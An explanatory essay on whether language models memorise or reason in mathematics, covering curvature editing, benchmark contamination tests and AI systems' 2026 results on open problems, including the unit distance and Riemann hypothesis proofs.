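Researchers can also use curvature to edit a model. Curvature is high in a given direction if changing the weights slightly in that direction raises the loss steeply. For a passage the model has memorised word for word, curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change is enough to break the recitation. But these directions differ from one memorised passage to another.

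When curvature is averaged over many texts, the weights used for recitation look flat and the weights that many texts share look steep. For example, a direction in weight space with a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts has an average of 1, while a direction with a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and 0 for the other texts has an average of only 0.1.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this to suppress recitation in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They estimated the average curvature on about 20 million tokens and split some of the weights in three of the model's 32 layers into components. They kept the steepest components, which accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on several tests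 of each kind.

| Ability | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit almost eliminated recitation and left logical reasoning intact, but it damaged arithmetic even more than factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 and 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

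One explanation is that the model had memorised its arithmetic, either as individual sums or as narrow rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found. But Merullo and colleagues point out that a precise mechanism used only for arithmetic, such as the helix, could look just as flat.

The results on facts show why the method can't separate these explanations. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. The model memorised both kinds, so the edit seems to remove whatever the model uses for only a few texts, whether memorised or computed. It would probably remove a rarely used general procedure along with the memorised passages, and keep a heuristic that the model uses for many texts.

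The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The mathematics tests consisted of two-digit sums, school word problems and multiple-choice questions, so the results provide little evidence about olympiad proofs.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports the effects of removing whole layers from Llama and Qwen models. Mathematical reasoning depended on a few critical layers, while factual recall had no layers that were as critical. Mathematics therefore differed from factual recall here, although it resembled it in the previous experiment. The critical layers stayed largely the same after reinforcement learning, which fits the view that such training builds on abilities the model already has.

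Curvature may also be better at describing a whole model than a single answer. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a related measure indicated when an image generator had begun memorising its training images, but not how often it copied any particular image. If language models are similar, curvature won't show whether a model recalled a particular proof.

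### Completing a problem from its opening words

A simpler approach is to test for verbatim memorisation of the exam by giving the model the first part of a problem and seeing whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the exact question from a well-known test, which asks for how many such *n* the number 2^24 is a perfect *n*th power, and then correctly answered 7. Given the same words, Llama 3.1 8B invented a different question.

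The table shows how often two models, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest word for word. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the AMC is the contest that leads to the AIME, and LiveMathBench is a newer collection.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
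| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly from only the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. The 2025 AIME was held after Qwen2.5 was released, so its problems could not have been in the training data. The sharp drop on the newer tests is strong evidence that the training data included many of the older problems, often with their solutions.

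The comparison with fresh problems is essential, because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each 2025 AIME problem, Qwen completed five of the 30 exactly and Llama completed three, although neither could have been trained on them. The test can also miss leaks, because a model trained on a translation or paraphrase of a problem may recall the answer but fail to reproduce the English text. And a model that can reproduce a problem may still be able to solve it without relying on memory.

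These leaks affect some of the evidence on reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 base model on the 2024 AIME, so some of its rare successes may have come from recall. Other researchers had reported that Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose even when training rewarded its answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady progress.

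They conclude that random rewards mainly helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. This is plausible, but the new problems were also long calculations, and the training gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. A later paper, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), looks inside the models for the mechanism by which reinforcement learning activates memorised shortcuts.

### New problems from old families

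The simplest protection against leaks is to use problems written after training ended. The model can't have memorised these problems or their solutions, but it may still recall patterns from similar ones.

The first problem of the 2026 olympiad was new, but its solution uses Euclid's method, which is more than two thousand years old, and the decades-old advice to look for an invariant. A search for matching text would not connect the problem with either. The completion test would not help either, because a model unable to predict any of the problem's wording could still have memorised every step of the solution.

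To rule out recall of a family of problems, you would have to remove every problem that uses their shared idea from the training data and retrain the model. Zeng and colleagues did this for the number zero. For an olympiad technique, someone would first have to recognise it throughout an enormous body of text, where it may appear under different names in textbooks, forum posts and research papers.

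### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Researchers can also give a trained model a new task that depends on the same underlying law as the old one. If the model learned the law, it should need only a few examples of the new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a transformer with 109 million weights, which they had trained to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

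The simulation used Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

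They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had heuristics for particular tasks rather than one law. Similarly, when models trained on the board game Othello were asked to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves, which were all they had needed to predict the next move.

A model can have a general method for predicting orbits without having learned Newton's law of gravitation. Before Newton, Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses. If you fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions, you can predict the rest of its path without knowing anything about forces.

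Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence of both methods in a simplified version of the experiment with one planet per system. The original model had split each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it never learned this well. The new study instead used continuous coordinates and added some noise during training. The model's method then seemed to depend on how many past positions it could use.

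When the model could use 100 past positions, simple probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal state almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), and the ellipse less well. The probes show that the internal state contains these quantities, but not that the model uses them. The model with the longer history predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse.

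Fitting an ellipse works for every orbit of one planet around a fixed sun, so it is a general procedure rather than a heuristic. But it fails when a third body pulls the planet off its ellipse, while Newton's law still applies. Similarly, a model could have a procedure that solves every problem in a mathematical family but lack the theory needed for a research problem just outside it. Testing for this as Vafa and colleagues did would require researchers to know in advance which theory the model should have learned, which is clear for orbits but usually not for a collection of olympiad problems.

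## How have AI systems fared on research mathematics?

You can give an AI system an unsolved problem and check any proof it writes, even though nobody knows in advance which theory the problem needs. Before 2026 such attempts seldom produced important results, so forecasts about research mathematics relied on competition scores and on hard questions that mathematicians had already answered. The systems that did badly on those questions in 2024 and 2025 are mostly not the ones that settled open problems in 2026.

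### Medals and research scores

The table compares scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reported in The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, with research-level results from about the same time.

| Year | Score out of 42 | Who graded it | Research level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 (silver) | The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Leading models: under 2% on FrontierMath |
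| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think: 35 (gold) | Olympiad coordinators | o4-mini: 6.3% on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model: 35 (gold) | Three former medallists | As above |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5: 42 (reported) | No official grader | Counterexamples to two well-known conjectures |

The perfect scores in 2026 come from the developers or outside testers such as SignalPilot Labs, so they are weaker evidence than Google's 2025 score, which was officially graded.

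The apparently wide gap in 2025 between competition and research mathematics comes from comparing different systems. The system with the low research score, o4-mini, was not one of those that reached gold in competition, so these figures don't show any single system doing well on one kind of mathematics and badly on the other.

A mistaken claim in October 2025 added to the doubts. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which made it a useful search tool, but it had not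 proved anything new.

### FrontierMath and the trouble with numerical answers

Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in 2024 with hundreds of original questions that typically take experts hours or days to solve. The first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Epoch AI describes the fourth as research-level mathematics.

A program checks only the final answer, so nobody has to read a proof, but a solver can sometimes reach that answer without one. Suppose you mark 20 points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside. How many regions do the lines divide the circle into? For one to eight points, you can draw the picture and count 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57 and 99. The first five numbers suggest doubling, which fails at the sixth. But if you take the differences between neighbouring numbers,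 then the differences between those, and do this four times in all, you get 1, 1, 1, 1. If you assume that the 1s continue, you can use addition to get 5,036 regions for 20 points. A program would accept this correct answer, even though you have not proved that the pattern continues.

Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from very low to nearly perfect in 14 months. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best systems solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, ranked OpenAI's o4-mini first with 6.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 solved none. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath questions, and Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected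 tier. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The corrections explain only part of this rise. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate as the whole collection, those errors could have lowered o4-mini's score by at most 42 points.

OpenAI's access to the questions is more of a concern. The company commissioned 300 of them and can see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI keeps back, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. However, Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. Digital Applied is a marketing business and not an ideal source, but if the figure is right, a model can do very well on these problems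 even if its developer didn't commission them.

### First Proof

First Proof, an experiment by a group of mathematicians, asked for proofs so that AI systems could not succeed by guessing answers. The mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research that they had already answered with short, unpublished proofs. The experiment therefore tests whether a system can prove what specialists have recently proved, which is harder than an olympiad but easier to attempt than a problem nobody has solved.

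In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI ran an unnamed internal model on all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct and the one for problem 2 incorrect. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several solutions that had at first looked credible. Some mathematicians who follow AI had expected about this level of success.

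The organisers kept tighter control of the second round. They ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing where they came from (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade across the four systems, but no single system necessarily solved all seven.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

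Adamczewski and Bloom built a test from unsolved problems. Bloom chose the problems he considered hardest and most interesting from the 652 open problems on his website, which gave 68 statements. Each problem had to be important enough that a solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so a correct guess without a proof doesn't count. It gets one attempt per problem, with 72 hours and $300 of computation, and has no internet access or human help.

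Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, disproving one statement with a counterexample at a cost of $218 and proving another at a cost of $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

These scores measure the ability to write proofs in Lean as well as to find them, and writing them can take far more work. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A system could therefore find a proof but exhaust its budget before finishing the translation.

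Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and spent over $220,000 in all. With these extra attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| All others | 0 of 172 |

Astra either solved a problem in at least a third of its attempts or never solved it. This looks like the levelling off expected from a solver that lacks some techniques, but most of the unsolved problems got only two to five attempts each. If each of the 172 attempts had a 1% chance of success, there would still be about an 18% chance that all of them failed.

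By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. The scores from the first run fairly measured what five systems could do at $300 a problem, but they poorly predicted which problems would remain unsolved two months later.

### Two counterexamples

The 18-page proof concerned the unit distance problem. If you place *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid, each point has up to four neighbours one unit away, so there are about 2*n* such pairs. Erdős knew of better arrangements, but in 1946 he conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than *n*.

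On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal reasoning model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by constructing arrangements of points with more pairs at unit distance than the conjecture allowed. According to The Indian Express, nine outside mathematicians, including Gowers, verified the construction and wrote it up, and Will Sawin of Princeton then improved the result. AI systems had solved Erdős problems before, but Adamczewski and Bloom describe many of those as obscure. They call AI's solution of three famous problems, including the unit distance problem, a "watershed moment".

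On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a map made of polynomials has a Jacobian determinant equal to the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks area near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

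Alpöge's counterexample maps three-dimensional space to itself. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension too, but the counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case. An explicit map like this is much easier to verify than a long proof because you can calculate its determinant with routine algebra.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced results on ten more problems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten had been open for at least a decade. The accompanying Lean code did not contain "sorry", which marks an unproved step. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and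 theoretical computer science*.

OpenAI estimated that the text the model generated to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

The most famous problems still seemed out of reach. Six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, were unsolved. The Decoder reported in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that Astra had failed on those too, though Noam Brown of OpenAI thought more computing power might change that. In the same month, a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six, but Anthropic reported that it had improved a related result in the attempt.

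### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to another of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

The Navier–Stokes problem can be posed with or without a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI's agents resolved a forced version, according to Hindustan Times. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem accepts a breakdown under a suitable smooth force as a solution, so a proof of such a breakdown could answer the prize question and still leave open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

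Hindustan Times also reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published related work on the day of OpenAI's announcement. They proved that a smooth force can make solutions of some fluid equations break down.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's system took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the run used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

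Four weeks later, Anders Hansen's team found that the Lean proof of this result doesn't match the paper. Hansen still believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times. If so, the paper's argument has not been checked by computer, and mathematicians who want to understand the verified proof have to work from the code. In late November, Hindustan Times still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem.

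### 372 out of about 4,000

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted what the papers claim to have achieved. The numbers in the first column are calculated from their percentages.

| | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
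| Published | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed as full solutions | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Claimed as solutions of special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
| With a complete Lean proof by 10 October | about 156 | 3.9% |

The 9.3% figure may understate the model's success rate. The papers cover the results that OpenAI considered significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may also have solved some less interesting problems.

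The number of Lean proofs has been growing. Hindustan Times (2026) counted only 127 problems with Lean code just after the release, and OpenAI had promised to add more. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after it published them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 papers, some of which had faulty proofs. Leech and colleagues regard repairs of this kind as normal in advanced mathematics. But according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told the website Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. It is therefore unknown what share of the unformalised papers is correct.

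The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros except some well-understood ones have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows, so they couldn't rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. It comes with a Lean proof, which an outside programmer has re-run.

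That result did not come from the usual procedure. OpenAI told Scientific American that for nearly all the others it gave one prompt to one agent, which used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. If that is right, people contributed very little beyond choosing the problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372.

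### Three more claims

On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. Hindustan Times reports that the first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about how little space you need to turn a thin needle around. Mathematicians had previously settled it for up to three dimensions.

The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain type of logic problem. OpenAI published the model's output for both results, so experts can check them.

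OpenAI has withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof related to another Millennium problem. It claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, exists in the mathematical sense. The prize problem also requires a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until then, outsiders cannot assess the claim.

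### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with an internal version of Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. A day later, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematics library, certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

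Lean can't check whether the code states the right theorem, so the reviewers used two independent tools to compare the theorem with Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland also found that the main theorems rely on no unproved assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Finally, Lean itself might contain a bug, so the proof was also run through several separately written checkers. Mint reports that two of these have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. After these checks, an error in the proof is very unlikely.

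The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and help describe primes that leave a given remainder, such as 1 when divided by 4. It does not cover the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who set the direction. The work began in earnest on 6 October and went through several approaches before the breakthrough on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

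He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end. He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The result shows what a strong specialist and a model can do together, but the model might not have found the proof if someone had simply asked for it. The research version of Claude that tried in August failed.

By December nobody had published a complete human-readable account. The widely reported length of 250,000 pages for a written version came from a joke, for which Alpöge apologised, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, its president, said these rules date from before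 AI and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

### A forecast and its missing failures

The test proposed in the Lean community in July 2025 was whether OpenAI would be proving open conjectures within months. The unit distance result came ten months later, and within another six months AI systems had contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The view that competition success would not carry over was wrong as a forecast about AI systems in general.

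It may have been right about the systems of 2025. None of them is known to have settled a problem as prominent as the unit distance conjecture, and researchers have not tested the gold-medal models on the problems that later models solved. Companies have also disclosed too little about how they train their models for anyone to tell whether the later ones rely on the methods of 2025 or on new ones.

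The successes don't show how often AI systems succeed, a problem Adamczewski and Bloom summarise as "a numerator without a denominator". In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao listed what announcements of AI results tend to leave out, including the failures, the cost and the amount of human guidance.

OpenAI has said how many problems its October results were drawn from, but has not listed them. A model would have produced 372 results if it solved 93% of the 400 easiest problems and none of the other 3,600, or if it solved 9.3% of the problems at every level of difficulty. The total therefore doesn't show whether the model reached a sharp limit or did equally well on easy and hard problems.

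The truth probably lies between these extremes. Leech and colleagues note that the release includes claimed results on 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models, so the model did not succeed only on easy ones. But they also mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the choice of problems. With the full list, mathematicians could check whether the failures cluster in particular fields or among the problems worked on longest.

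## Do the machine proofs recombine known techniques or introduce new ones?

OpenAI has not listed the problems its model failed on, but mathematicians can read the proofs it produced and work out where the ideas came from. If a system has only a fixed store of techniques, every technique in its proofs should already be in the literature, whereas a system that can derive techniques it lacks should sometimes use one that specialists have never seen.

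The unit distance counterexample is the best documented case. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote it up.

### From a grid to a growing number system

In a plain square grid, each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1. Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance and then shrinking the grid. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65. The steps to them are (1, 8) and (4, 7), with the coordinates in either order and each positive or negative. Dividing every coordinate in the grid by √65 turns these into unit distances.

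There are so many steps because 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes factorise once you allow *i*, the square root of −1: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of each gives, for example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are the steps (4, 7) and (8, −1). Every further prime of this kind adds a two-way choice and doubles the number of neighbours, so 65 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But it also makes the squared distance 17 times larger, so the grid needs about 17 times as many points. The next primes are larger, so the grid has to grow by a larger factor for each doubling. That is why Erdős's arrangement has only slightly more than *n* pairs.

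OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. A number field is what you get by adding roots of polynomials, such as *i* or √5, to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is how many fractions you need to specify one of its numbers, so Erdős's grid uses a field of degree 2. In a field of high degree, one prime can split into many factors. The example in the simplified proof uses 101, which splits into *f* pairs of factors in suitable fields of degree 2*f*. Each pair offers a choice, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with *f*. Only some combinations correspond to numbers in the field, but if you use each factor enough times, exponentially many do.

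The numbers in such a field behave like points in 2*f* dimensions, and the construction flattens a block of them onto the plane. A simpler case shows why flattening helps. If you draw *f* arrows of length 1 in unrelated directions and mark every point you can reach by adding some of them together, you get 2^f points, each one unit away from *f* others. With 20 arrows, you get about a million points with 20 neighbours each. In the new construction, the number of points and the number of neighbours each point has both grow exponentially with *f*. The model used a special type of field in which a step of length 1 in the plane is also short in all the other dimensions, so most steps stay inside the block.

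Suppose there are *n* points, with *n* at most A^f, and each has at least B^f neighbours on average. Then B^f is at least n^(log B / log A), and the number of pairs is at least half of n^(1 + log B / log A). Erdős had conjectured that no fixed exponent above 1 was possible, so this disproves the conjecture if A and B stay fixed, with B greater than 1, as *f* grows. Keeping A and B fixed requires an infinite sequence of fields whose numbers don't become too thinly spread as the degree rises. For the example with 101, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38.

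### Where the ingredients came from

Most of this was already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich had shown that infinite sequences of suitable fields exist, and other mathematicians had used them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about splitting primes for another purpose, where they needed to produce only one number rather than many. Alon and colleagues single out letting the degree grow without limit in this problem as the novel step.

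Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people could easily have missed that step. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more of its numbers. This gives the same bound as the original grid whichever field you choose, so trying a few fields wouldn't show that the choice matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree and made no progress. He had thought of increasing the degree, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

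The model's argument was more complicated than necessary because it used many primes at once and had to balance their number against the spread of the field. Sawin saw that one prime is enough, and a published theorem by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna would also have removed the need for balancing. The model therefore did not simply reproduce the strongest known result. It may have derived the weaker version, or it may have memorised that version and not the stronger one.

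Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Thomas Bloom thought some specialists would be disappointed because the counterexample did not require powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

### How large a hint would an expert have needed?

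Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the group of experts who studied the model's counterexample would have found one themselves if they had spent as long looking. But nobody had a reason to bring them together, because most people believed the conjecture and few who worked on it knew the relevant number theory.

If Wood is right, solving the problem only required combining existing techniques well. However, her imagined group starts with two valuable pieces of information that the model did not have: that the conjecture is false and that number theory is the right expertise.

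Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure this. In his view, a proof's difficulty depends on the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. An expert without a *k*-bit hint could try all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers proposes a measure like 2^k + *t*, where *t* is the time the expert needs once they have the hint. The hint "look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, but Gowers would count it as more because it is so surprising here. A later hint would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded.

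Gowers guesses that the complete set of hints is fairly short. He thinks an expert would have needed a much longer set to find Guth and Katz's proof on the related problem of distinct distances between points, because that proof used several ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He stresses that he is speculating and that algebraic number theory is not his field. He would still have recommended without hesitation that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, publish the counterexample.

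Arul Shankar gives the model more credit. He read its chain of thought, which consists mostly of attempts to build a counterexample. The model moves quickly through ideas from many areas, then becomes methodical once it reaches the crucial one. Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

A later experiment suggests that persistence may account for a good deal. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many agents work on a problem in rounds and pass on partial results, objections and failed attempts. Running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds. Its developers say the draft reaches the central design of OpenAI's solution, but this is their own judgement, and a draft is not a verified proof. They also already knew that the conjecture was false, and if their instructions revealed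 this, the system had the first of Gowers's hints.

### Judgements of the October proofs

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. That explanation applies less well to the October results, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 (21%) as counterexamples.

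OpenAI's October proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 is 199 pages long. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve (a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those divisible by certain primes). That description sounds modest, but two number theorists considered the result extraordinary. Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

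Two other OpenAI proofs use a technique that Roman Sauer had already used in a paper with Sabine Braun. It replaces a manifold (a curved space) with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes it as a favourite trick and says that both the trick and the paper appear in the solutions. He says the two problems could hardly be further apart, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The technique was known, but the model identified two unfamiliar places where it would work.

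Henry Yuen similarly writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one of the August proofs starts where his 2016 paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in other fields probably know. A month earlier, he had tried the problem with GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may contain a newer idea. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns large sets of equations of the form x − y = b, modulo a large prime. It says that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and others. In a talk announcement in Planet Musings (2026), she describes the innovation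 as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool in her field, so the new construction builds on a known technique.

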